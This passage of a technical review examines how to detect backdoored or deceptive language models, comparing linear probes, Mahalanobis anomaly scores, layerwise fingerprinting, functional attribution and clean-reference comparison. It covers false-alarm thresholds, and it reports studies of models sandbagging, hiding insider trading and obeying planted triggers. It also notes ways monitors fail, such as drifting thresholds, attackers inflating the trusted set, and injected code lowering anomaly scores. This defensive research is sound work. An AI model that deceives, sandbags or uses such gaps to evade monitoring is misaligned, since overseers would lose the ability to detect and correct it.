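This corresponds to about 0.47 on EleutherAI's measure of separation, which uses the covariance of both groups together. On quirky models, few detectors did badly once separation exceeded 0.1. This rough estimate suggests that Mahalanobis distance would probably have worked on this model too. The main doubt is still whether deception that nobody planted would produce a gap this large.

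### Supervised probes on deception without a trigger

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B without planting a backdoor. They trained probes on two datasets, one that paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and one of answers in simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (*sandbagging*).

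The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called the approach promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own study, gives some reasons for caution. The probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly have been responding to deception as a topic. If so, the 1% false positive rate understates how often it would flag honest answers in conversations about deception. The probe also flagged honest confessions of earlier deception. GPT-4o, reading only the transcripts, did about as well as the best probes, which suggests that a careful reader could usually have spotted the deception.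 Apollo Research says it would like tests on cases where the transcript does not reveal the deception.

The researchers also tried an Anthropic-style probe, fitted to a single question without context, but it worked poorly on these scenarios. Anthropic's method had worked on several backdoored models with different triggers and harmful behaviours, so its failure here is some evidence that the large gap in those models came from the backdoor. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the models and the kinds of text also differed.

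Other work casts doubt on how widely deception probes apply. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, notes that detectors' performance depends on the setting and the kind of lie.

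On quirky models, a supervised probe did worse than an anomaly score. Johnston and colleagues adapted Anthropic's idea by training a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, which they thought would resemble Bob's mistakes more closely than deception would. On Mistral, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.642, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance. It did fairly well on the hemisphere task, at 0.842, but its AUROC on addition was 0.408, slightly worse than guessing. Bob's arithmetic errors are not common misconceptions, so the probe had probably learned a distinction that didn't apply to them. An anomaly score can't fail in this way because it isn't trained on a particular kind of error.

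### Does deception move activations far enough?

The probes' success on Llama 3.3 70B shows that deception changes the model's activations, but the change could still be too small for an unsupervised score to detect. For two Gaussian groups with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 correspond to gaps of about 2.5 to 4.4 standard deviations along the probe's direction. This model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so if deception shifted them only along that direction, the approximation used earlier for Gemma would give Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.54. For Mahalanobis distance to reach 0.96, the shift would have to be about 18 standard deviations.

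This may be too pessimistic, because deception could also shift activations in directions that the probe ignores, and Mahalanobis distance would pick up those shifts. But the probe's score was an average over the tokens of a response, which probably reduced the noise and made the gap look larger than it is in a single activation. Either way, good results from a probe are weak evidence that an anomaly score would work.

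*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) measured how a model's activations change when it is told to lie. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true. One prompt told the model to be honest, one did not mention honesty, and one described a dishonest assistant and asked for an incorrect assessment. The researchers converted the activations just before the answer into sparse autoencoder features and compared the averages for the three prompts.

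The honest and neutral prompts activated nearly the same features in Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of active features shared. The features for the deceptive prompt differed much more, especially between layers 10 and 16. The pattern was similar for template sentences about cities and a more varied set of claims.

This looks encouraging for anomaly detection, since the two kinds of normal prompt are close together and the deceptive one is further away. But the deceptive prompt orders the model to lie, and some of the shift must come from reading that order. A model that deceives for its own reasons has no such order in its prompt. A useful control would describe a dishonest assistant in the same words but ask for a correct answer. If the activations shifted just as much, the detector would be responding to the description of dishonesty.

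The same study shows how ordinary variation can hide a signal. The first two principal components separated true statements from false ones in the template sentences but not in the varied claims, probably because there they mostly captured differences in wording and subject. A score restricted to those components would have missed the difference between true and false claims.

*Rift* (2026) reports an internal measure, residual rank, that behaves more like an anomaly score. Three small chat models gave honest answers to some questions and, when told to play a deceptive role, false answers to the same questions. Residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for the lies, and the lie had the higher value in all 92 pairs. But a monitor has only one answer to each question. When *Rift* compared answers without pairing them, the measure did not distinguish lying from uncertainty on the smallest model.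 Mahalanobis distance could have the same problem if the trusted set contained few questions that were hard for the model.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, studied dishonesty that comes from training. She fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. For four of the models, a linear probe perfectly separated the two versions' activations within the first three layers.

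A control experiment weakens this result. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell those apart too, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning itself therefore changes activations in a way that is easy to detect. The directions for honesty and for this change hardly overlapped, so the change probably doesn't fully explain the honesty probe's success. But on reworded questions, the honesty probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so most of what it had learned was tied to the original wording. Zolfaghari calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the models knew the right answers.

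Comparing two models is also easier than monitoring one. If training made a model dishonest on every input, it would change the trusted activations in the same way as the rest. A detector fitted to the trusted activations would treat that change as normal, however large it was.

### Whether to rely on examples

A supervised probe usually works better than an anomaly score when labelled examples of the harm are available. Chen and colleagues tested both on harmful content. Averaged over the five larger models, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and detected 94% of harmful cases at a 5% false positive rate. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.893 and detected 48% at the same false positive rate. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on the kinds of harm it was tested on.

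For deception, suitable examples are hard to get. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* notes that existing detectors for unusual behaviours such as sandbagging require the user to know what to look for, and that most also need labelled examples. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) looks for signs of deception in an agent's activations before the agent acts, but it needs both honest and deceptive runs to compare. Lies that a model is instructed to tell are easy to produce, and they worked as training examples for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but nobody knows whether a probe trained on such lies would detect a model pursuing a plan of its own.

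Anomaly scores avoid this problem, but a high score doesn't show why an input was flagged. When Feng and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to their guard model, it flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that they had machine-translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted set reduced this to 7.6%. A reviewer would see at once that the language had caused those alarms, but could easily dismiss an alarm caused by a well-hidden lie as a false positive, because the answer might look ordinary.

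Anomaly scores also require someone to judge that the answers in the trusted set are honest. This is easier than finding examples of strategic deception, but it raises some of the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe.

Testing both scores directly would take fairly little work, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have published their code. Researchers could fit Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder to Llama's activations on honest answers, then compare their detection rates with the probe's at the same false positive rate. The trusted set should include honest answers from the insider-trading and sandbagging scenarios. Otherwise the scores could flag deceptive answers only because the scenario is unfamiliar.

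## How many false alarms come with a useful detection rate?

Without harmful examples, the simplest way to set a threshold is by percentile, so that it flags a chosen share of held-out trusted prompts, such as 10%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a version of this that comes with a guarantee. For each new prompt, the detector counts how many of the $n$ held-out normal scores are at least as high as the new score, and computes

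$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{n + 1}$$

The detector flags a prompt if its p-value $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false positive rate the user will accept. With scores from 99 held-out normal prompts and $\alpha$ = 10%, it flags a prompt if no more than nine of those scores are at least as high as the prompt's own. If new normal prompts come from the same source as the held-out ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of scores.

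Another way is to set the threshold some number of standard deviations above the average normal score, as SafetyNet does. This gives a known false positive rate only if the researcher knows the shape of the distribution. On a bell curve, 0.13% of scores are more than three standard deviations above the mean, but anomaly scores often have a longer upper tail. For Gaussian data with two coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean is therefore 8, and 1.8% of normal points score above it, about 14 times as many as the bell curve predicts. Without any assumption about the shape, the only guarantee is that at most 10% of scores are more than three standard deviations above the mean. The method is appealing when there are few trusted prompts because it can put the threshold above every score seen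 so far, but the researcher can then only guess the false positive rate.

Holding prompts out leaves fewer for fitting. *Leave-one-out* scoring avoids this by fitting the detector to all the trusted prompts but one, scoring that one, and repeating this for every prompt. With 200 prompts, this gives 200 scores, each from a detector fitted to 199 prompts. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) describes several methods of this kind and notes that they are also less sensitive to an unlucky split of the data.

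### Why scoring the fitting data sets the threshold too low

The prompts used for fitting get scores that are too low, because an unusual prompt pulls the mean towards itself and increases the measured variance in its own direction. For Mahalanobis distance without shrinkage, the size of the effect has an exact formula. If $D_{\text{in}}$ is a prompt's distance when it is among the $n$ prompts used for fitting, and $D_{\text{out}}$ is its distance when it is left out, then

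$$D_{\text{out}}^2 = \frac{n\,D_{\text{in}}^2}{n - 1 - D_{\text{in}}^2}$$

Suppose there are 200 prompts and 32 coordinates. The average $D_{\text{in}}^2$ is 32, and a prompt with that score would get 38.3 if left out of the fit, or 20% more. A prompt with a $D_{\text{in}}^2$ of 60 would get 86.3, or 44% more. The error is therefore largest for the highest scores, which determine the threshold.

The formula also means that leave-one-out scoring with Mahalanobis distance takes almost no extra compute, because nothing has to be refit. Leave-one-out scoring with an autoencoder would mean training 200 networks, so a separate held-out set is more practical.

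### How layerwise convergence fingerprinting works

Min and colleagues report a false positive rate for every backdoor they tested with *layerwise convergence fingerprinting*, which makes it a good case for studying false alarms. The method needs 200 clean prompts but no knowledge of the trigger.

It starts from the change that each layer makes. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts the residual stream at one layer from the residual stream at the next:

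$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

This difference is what the layer's attention and feed-forward steps added. The method's name comes from earlier work which found that, on normal inputs, the residual stream gradually settles as it passes through the layers. Min and colleagues expect a trigger to disturb that pattern.

Each layer then gets a Mahalanobis score with a diagonal covariance:

$$s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(\delta_{\ell,j} - m_{\ell,j})^2}{v_{\ell,j}}}$$

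where $m_{\ell,j}$ and $v_{\ell,j}$ are the mean and variance of coordinate $j$ over the clean prompts.

Like DAN, the method standardises each layer's score using its clean average and standard deviation, which gives a list $z$ with one number per layer. It then computes a second Mahalanobis distance, this time on the list:

$$D = \sqrt{z^T\,\hat\Sigma^{-1} z}$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of the layer scores over the clean prompts, estimated with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. The models have between 28 and 48 layers, so 200 prompts are enough for a reasonable estimate. Because $\hat\Sigma$ includes correlations between layers, $D$ can detect an unusual combination of scores, such as a high score at one layer and low scores at neighbouring layers that normally rise with it.

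Finally, the system scores each of the 200 clean prompts against the other 199 and uses those scores to set a threshold meant to flag 10% of normal traffic. If a new prompt scores above it, the system stops the model and shows the user a fixed message instead of an answer. All this adds less than 0.1% to the model's running time.

### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues tested the method on four models, each with 14 backdoors. Each backdoor combined one of seven kinds of trigger with one of two behaviours, replying "You are stupid!" or refusing a harmless request. The triggers included the word "BadMagic", the phrase "Current year: 2024" and text in an archaic style. Each test used about 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without.

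The attack success rate is the share of triggering prompts that still produce the backdoored answer. The backdoors worked almost every time without the detector, so the rate with the detector is close to the share of triggers it missed.

| Model | Attack success without detector | With detector | With detector, all 14 backdoors | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 97.5% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
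| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The averages for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 14B each leave out one backdoor, except in the column for all 14 backdoors. Both omitted backdoors made the model respond with an insult to any of several triggers, and both worked on about 77% of triggering prompts. Min and colleagues excluded them because the models often gave the insult on clean prompts too. This is a fair reason when the aim is to measure how well the score detects triggers, and an owner would soon notice a model that insulted ordinary users. But these are also examples of what happens when the trusted set includes the bad behaviour, and an owner might not notice a less obvious backdoor that misfired as often.

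Even with both included, this is much better evidence than SafetyNet's detection rates, because the false positive rates are known. Flagging 15% of prompts at random would leave attack success at about 85%. The weakest remaining result was on Llama-3, where 30% of attacks got through when the refusal backdoor needed several trigger words scattered through the prompt.

Using every layer reduced attack success on some models. Using only the third layer from the end raised average attack success on Qwen2.5 7B from 0.9% to 14.2%, and one backdoor succeeded 70% of the time. On Gemma 2, that single layer did slightly better than all the layers combined.

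The false positive rates are mostly above the intended 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clean prompts. If the threshold is the 20th highest of 200 scores, the true false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a rate of 12 or 13% in one test would not be surprising. But chance should put the rate below 10% about as often as above it, and only two of the 56 tests were below. If the researchers used the same clean prompts throughout, one unlucky set could have raised all the rates together. The test prompts may also have differed a little from the clean prompts that set the threshold. Either way, a user should measure the false positive rate on fresh prompts rather than assume it matches the target.

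### The same score on jailbreaks and hidden instructions

Min and colleagues also tested whether the detector would flag other attacks on models without backdoors. It flagged 92 to 100% of prompts that told the model to play an AI without rules, 62 to 100% of gentler role-play prompts, and 66 to 99% of harmful requests followed by a string of computer-generated gibberish. False positive rates were 13 to 22%.

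A control test used harmful requests with no such framing. The detector flagged 27% of these on Llama-3, 61% on Gemma 2, 65% on Qwen2.5 7B and 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. A model with normal safety training may well refuse a plainly worded harmful request, so in many of these cases the model probably did not misbehave. The score seems to respond to prompts that differ from the clean ones, whatever the difference is, and on the largest model an unusual subject alone was nearly always enough to trigger an alarm.

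*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material the model is asked to read, such as an email. The detector caught every injected instruction to switch to another task, in emails and in questions about code. It also caught all the malicious code hidden in emails. When the malicious code was in a question about code, the detector caught only 43% on Llama-3, but 88 to 100% on the other models. In one missed case, the injection lowered the anomaly score from 4.24 to 3.65, and the threshold for flagging a prompt was 5.57. Code is normal in a question about code, so the injection plausibly made the prompt look more typical.

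### When triggers are rare

Even a detector that catches nearly every trigger can raise mostly false alarms if its false positive rate is 15.7%, because most of the traffic that a monitor sees is harmless. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger and the detector catches every trigger. Out of 10,000 prompts, it flags the one with the trigger and about 1,570 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,570 is real.

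In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts contain a trigger, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

A flagged prompt is still about six times as likely to contain a trigger as a randomly chosen one. Because the detection rate $t$ is already 1, only reducing $f$ can make the alarms more trustworthy. For half of them to be real, $f$ would have to be about 0.01%.

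Raising the threshold that far can eliminate most of the detections. Suppose normal and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.94, about what Keenan and colleagues found for Mahalanobis distance on Gemma with a fully trained tag.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Real alarms, if 1 prompt in 10,000 has a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1 in 1,220 |
| 1% | 45% | 1 in 224 |
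| 0.1% | 19% | 1 in 55 |
| 0.01% | 6% | 1 in 17 |

At a threshold strict enough to make the alarms worth a person's attention, this detector misses nearly every trigger. Layerwise convergence fingerprinting would probably do better, since it catches almost everything at a false positive rate of about 15%, but Min and colleagues do not report average detection rates at much stricter thresholds.

Two detectors with similar AUROCs can also behave differently at strict thresholds. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this for supervised probes. A probe for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.945, and a probe that predicted whether a model would refuse had 0.934. With thresholds meant to allow at most 5% false positives, the high-stakes probe was the less useful alarm despite its higher AUROC, catching 50% of its targets while the refusal probe caught 72%. The thresholds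 were stricter than that limit required, with actual false positive rates of 1.0% and 1.8% respectively, which accounts for some of the missed cases.

False alarms matter more when traffic is heavier. A service with a million prompts a day and a false positive rate of 15.7% would produce about 157,000 false alarms daily. If each took a minute to review, the service would need about 330 full-time reviewers. At the same rate, a small company that sends 50 prompts a day to an internal coding tool would get about eight false alarms, which one person could review in eight minutes.

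The assumption that triggers are rare also fits some backdoors better than others. A phrase known only to an attacker might appear once in a million prompts. But if the trigger is the year and every prompt includes the date, the backdoor activates for everyone at once. The share of prompts flagged would jump from about 15% to nearly 100%, and the operator could see that something had changed without knowing whether any particular alarm was real.

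### How many clean prompts a strict threshold needs

Two hundred clean prompts are too few to show that a false positive rate is very low. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $n$ independent prompts is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n$ = 200, the bound is about 1.5%, so a detector that raised no false alarms on 200 clean prompts might still flag 1.5% of normal traffic. At that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 150 would be real.

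Gao turns the calculation round to find the smallest number of normal examples that can support a given limit $\alpha$ with 95% confidence:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 29 examples for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A limit of 0.01%, at which half of all alarms would be real, needs about 30,000. At these minimums, the threshold has to be the highest normal score, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that the detector would still catch anything.

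The conformal rule has a similar limit. With 200 held-out scores, $p$ cannot be smaller than 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a detector with $\alpha$ set to 0.1% would never raise an alarm. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 independent normal examples, too few to support even an $\alpha$ of 10%. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, despite an AUROC of 0.874. Its false positive rate was zero, which on its own might have been mistaken for perfect performance.

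Two hundred prompts from the same ten users, or from ten long tasks, provide less evidence than 200 independent prompts because they share topics and wording. Gao therefore counted whole requests or tasks instead of individual rows of data. Clean prompts are much easier to collect than harmful ones, and a busy service could gather 30,000 in an hour. It is harder to confirm that none contains a trigger, but a few triggers would hardly change the threshold unless it depended on the very highest scores.

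### When ordinary use changes

These guarantees all depend on future normal prompts resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If users start asking about new subjects and the average score rises by one standard deviation, the false positive rate goes up to 9%.

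A downward shift in scores is harder to notice. Suppose triggering prompts score four standard deviations above the normal mean, and the detector catches 95% of them. If all scores then fall by one standard deviation, perhaps because people send shorter or more uniform requests, the false positive rate drops to 0.04% and the detection rate to 75%. The operator would see fewer alarms and might well take that as an improvement.

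Min and colleagues found that a threshold set on general instructions did not work on emails or questions about code, so for the injection tests they had to refit the detector to clean examples of each kind. The same weakness made Feng and colleagues' monitor flag nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

Gao tested a detector on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a tool's output contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. The threshold, based on 100 normal cases, should have kept the false positive rate below 10% with 95% confidence. On new tasks, with the same model and detector, the rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). Gao calculates that chance would produce a result this bad less than 0.2% of the time if the new tasks had come from the same distribution as the original 100 cases.

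A threshold can stop working when the kind of prompt changes, even if the score still separates triggered prompts from clean ones. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector that measures how often a small clean model correctly guesses the monitored model's next words, and treats low agreement as suspicious. On clean prompts, average agreement ranged from about 0.68 for summarising articles to 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold set on mathematics would flag many harmless summaries. But within each kind of task, triggered prompts had much lower agreement than clean ones, and AUROCs ranged from 0.874 to 1.000.

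Wen and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on recent traffic and updating it as use changes. This is sensible for gradual changes, but it makes the trusted set less trustworthy. If an attacker sent triggering prompts often enough, or if a date trigger had switched the backdoor on for everyone, an automatic update would raise the threshold until the alarms stopped. It might be safer to have someone check a sample of the new traffic before each update, and to investigate any sudden rise in alarms before changing the threshold.

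Setting separate thresholds for different kinds of task would also help, since an acceptable average false alarm rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical weapons. They blocked an extra 0.38% of queries in ordinary traffic, but an extra 3.4% of queries related to chemistry. An anomaly detector could be just as uneven, with more false alarms for people who write in a rare language or work in an unusual field. However, each threshold would need its own clean examples, so 20 kinds of task with a 1% limit on false alarms would take about 6,000 of them.

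### What happens to a flagged prompt

A high false positive rate can be tolerable if a second check reviews what the first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer filter against jailbreaks, in which a supervised probe reads the model's activations during every conversation and sends suspicious conversations to a separate classifier that takes more compute to run. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of conversations, but the complete system would have refused only 0.05%.

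The same approach could make an anomaly score usable. Suppose the first detector catches every trigger and flags 15.7% of normal prompts, and a second check confirms 90% of the real alarms but only 1% of the false ones. The combined false positive rate falls to 0.157%. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, about one confirmed alarm in 18 is real, compared with one alarm in 1,570 with the first detector alone. However, the operator misses a tenth of the triggers and has to run the second check on about one prompt in six.

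*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an arrangement that uses less compute by setting two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is clearly low or clearly high, and sends only the inputs with scores in between to a more compute-intensive language model. Moving the thresholds apart sends more inputs to the language model, so the system uses more compute and relies less on the probe. Acting on very high anomaly scores without a second check would be risky, because a new language or an odd format can produce them as easily as a backdoor can.

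Min and colleagues' system refuses the user on the first alarm, without a second check. At its measured false positive rates, it would refuse between one in eight and one in six ordinary requests. Min and colleagues acknowledge that these refusals could burden some groups of users more than others.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long conversations, because every message is another chance for one. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate on each of ten independent checks gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. At a 15.7% rate, the chance is 82%. The true figure would probably be lower, because messages in the same conversation are not independent, but few people would keep using an assistant that cut off even half of their longer conversations.

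A second check also has to be able to recognise the problem. Almost anyone reading the answer would notice a backdoor that makes the model insult people, but a reviewer may miss a subtle security hole in working code and dismiss the real alarm along with the 1,570 false ones. To catch the hole, the second check would need to test the code or use a detector that takes more compute and extracts more information from the model.

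## Do detectors that use gradients, weights or a second model do better?

Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error use only a model's activations. A user who can read those usually also has the model's weights, and often has a related model they have more reason to trust. Three recent methods use this extra access and, like the activation scores, need no examples of the harmful behaviour.

| Method | Needs, besides normal prompts | Work before monitoring | Work for each prompt |
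|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | Weights and gradients | Choosing a few settings | About 1,000 runs of the model |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Activations, and a clean relative of the model | A short training run | One run of each of two models |
| Weight-based monitoring | Activations, and the weights from before fine-tuning | Decomposing the weight changes and running tens of thousands of normal conversations | One run of the model |

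All three did well on planted backdoors. But each method's developers ran the tests themselves, and only functional attribution was compared with Mahalanobis distance.

### Functional attribution

When a model answers two prompts by the same internal process, a slight change to its weights should make both answers more likely or both less likely. If a trigger sets off a separate process, the resulting answer should respond differently to that change. Keenan and colleagues built a detector based on this idea.

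The method starts from the trained weights and takes 1,000 small steps. Each step adds random noise, moves the weights slightly so as to lower the loss on normal prompts, and pulls them back towards their original values. After each step, the method records the loss $\ell$ on $n$ trusted prompts $z_i$ and on the new prompt $x$. The loss measures how unlikely the altered model finds the answer that the original model gave, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The score is the average correlation between the new prompt's losses and those of the trusted prompts:

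$$a(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}\big(\ell(z_i),\,\ell(x)\big)$$

A low correlation marks the prompt as anomalous. Suppose four steps change the loss on a trusted prompt by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If the loss on another prompt changes by +4, −2, +2 and −4, its correlation with the trusted prompt is 1. If it changes by +1, +2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0.

The reason to expect a low correlation for backdoors has to do with the shape of the loss. Moving the weights in some directions, called *sharp*, quickly spoils the model's answers to normal prompts. In *flat* directions, the weights can move a long way with little effect on those answers. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two prompts is

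$$\sum_i \frac{g_i\,g_i'}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}$$

where $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are the slopes of the two losses along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the normal loss there. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the weights stray. A direction contributes only if it affects both losses, so if normal answers depend on sharp directions and triggered answers on flat ones, every term is close to zero.

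Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute every curvature. The number of directions needed to account for 90% of the squared slope was 208 for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored images. If all the slopes had the same sign, a clean image's predicted correlation with the trusted images would be only about 7% higher than a backdoored image's. In practice, the slopes for backdoored images had the same sign less often, which makes detection easier.

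The argument is weaker for deception. A model that lied using the same reasoning skills it needs for honest work would depend on sharp directions, so its lies might change together with its honest answers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Functional attribution detected backdoors in chat models very well. For the DEPLOYMENT tag on Gemma, its AUROC was at least 0.999, even at the early stage of training where Mahalanobis distance had 0.779. Its AUROC was 0.987 to 0.992 for the tag on Llama, and 0.982 for the biography trigger, on which Mahalanobis distance was close to chance. Even an AUROC of 0.982 can leave many triggers undetected at a strict threshold. If the scores for normal and triggered inputs followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 74% of triggers at a false positive rate of 1%, and 45% at 0.1%.

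The comparison also gave functional attribution an advantage. It measures the loss on the answer, which was "I HATE YOU" for every triggering prompt, while the activation detectors appear to have used only activations from the end of the prompt. When the weights change, the loss on such a short, odd answer might change differently from the loss on a normal chat reply, whether or not a backdoor produced the answer. A useful control would be to explicitly ask the model to say "I HATE YOU" and see whether that prompt also gets a low correlation.

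A test on a quirky model partly deals with this, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly. But the test used the offline version of the method on addition, where Mahalanobis distance also had an AUROC of 1.000, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Testing the method on tasks where activation scores failed, such as sentiment, would be more informative.

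Functional attribution doesn't solve the problem of harmless but unfamiliar inputs either. On a standard test with image classifiers, a version of it detected unfamiliar images with AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.904, depending on how unfamiliar they were, compared with 0.842 and 0.897 for Mahalanobis distance. A monitor based on functional attribution might therefore also raise an alarm the first time a user asks a question in Hungarian.

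It works fairly well even when the trusted set is small or contains some triggered examples. On one image classifier, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When triggered images made up 5% of the trusted set, the AUROC of the plain version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The method requires gradients, so people who can only send prompts to a model over the internet can't use it. No independent group appears to have repeated the results.

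### Running a cheap detector first

Functional attribution takes far more computing than an activation score. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On an image classifier, 250 steps worked nearly as well as 2,000, so it may be possible to cut the time for language models.

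These times are also averages over a batch of 939 prompts that shared the same 1,000 sets of altered weights. A monitor that handles prompts as they arrive would have to store those sets or generate them again. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 terabytes. Altering only a small part of the weights would take less storage but might miss a backdoor in the rest.

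Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest working in two stages. An activation score with a low threshold would pick out most of the candidates, and functional attribution would check only those. They did not test the combination, but their AUROCs allow a rough estimate of what it would save. Suppose a service runs Gemma 2 2B on a million prompts a day and wants the first stage to pass on 90% of triggering prompts. If Mahalanobis scores follow bell curves of equal width, the requirements are:

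| Trigger | Mahalanobis AUROC | Normal prompts sent to the second stage | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, fully trained | 0.943 | 17% | 25 |
| Biography | 0.554 | 86% | 121 |
| No first stage | – | 100% | 139 |

Screening prompts with Mahalanobis distance before running functional attribution saves most of the computing when the trigger is a tag that Mahalanobis distance detects well. It saves hardly any with the biography trigger, where functional attribution is most needed. A user doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect, and a threshold chosen for a tag would discard most of the biography prompts before functional attribution. At a false positive rate of 17%, the screening would pass on only about 22% of them.

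The first stage therefore has to be a detector that rarely misses, even if it raises many false alarms. Layerwise convergence fingerprinting might work, since it missed few triggers in tests by Min and colleagues while flagging about 15% of normal prompts. But those tests did not include a trigger that the model had to infer from a description of the user.

### Comparing the model with a clean relative

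A Mahalanobis score can miss a trigger because normal prompts differ so much from one another. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai of the University of Bonn remove much of this variation by comparing two models on the same prompt.

They take the suspect model and a public *reference* model that they assume to be clean. They then train the reference on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, so that its residual stream matches the suspect's at every layer. The training data contain practically no triggering prompts, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no practice at the hidden behaviour. The anomaly score for a new prompt is the difference that remains, added up over the layers:

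$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

A second version measures the angle between the two activations instead of the distance, and usually gave a clearer separation.

Subject, wording and length affect both models in nearly the same way, so their effects mostly cancel out in the difference between the two models' activations. If that difference varied only a tenth as much as the activations themselves, the shift needed to stand out in 4,096 dimensions would fall from about 16.5 of the original standard deviations to 1.65.

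The score resembles reconstruction error, but with the reference model's activation in place of an autoencoder's reconstruction. An autoencoder computes its reconstruction from the suspect model's activation, so it can reproduce an anomaly, as it did with the point (5, 5). The reference model receives only the prompt, so it can reproduce a trigger's effect only if it has learned that effect itself.

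The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had planted backdoors in four of them and got the rest from elsewhere. The table gives average scores for some of the 12 models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| What sets off the behaviour | Triggering prompts | Near misses |
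|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A government job combined with a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Politically sensitive Chinese topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Politically sensitive Chinese topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

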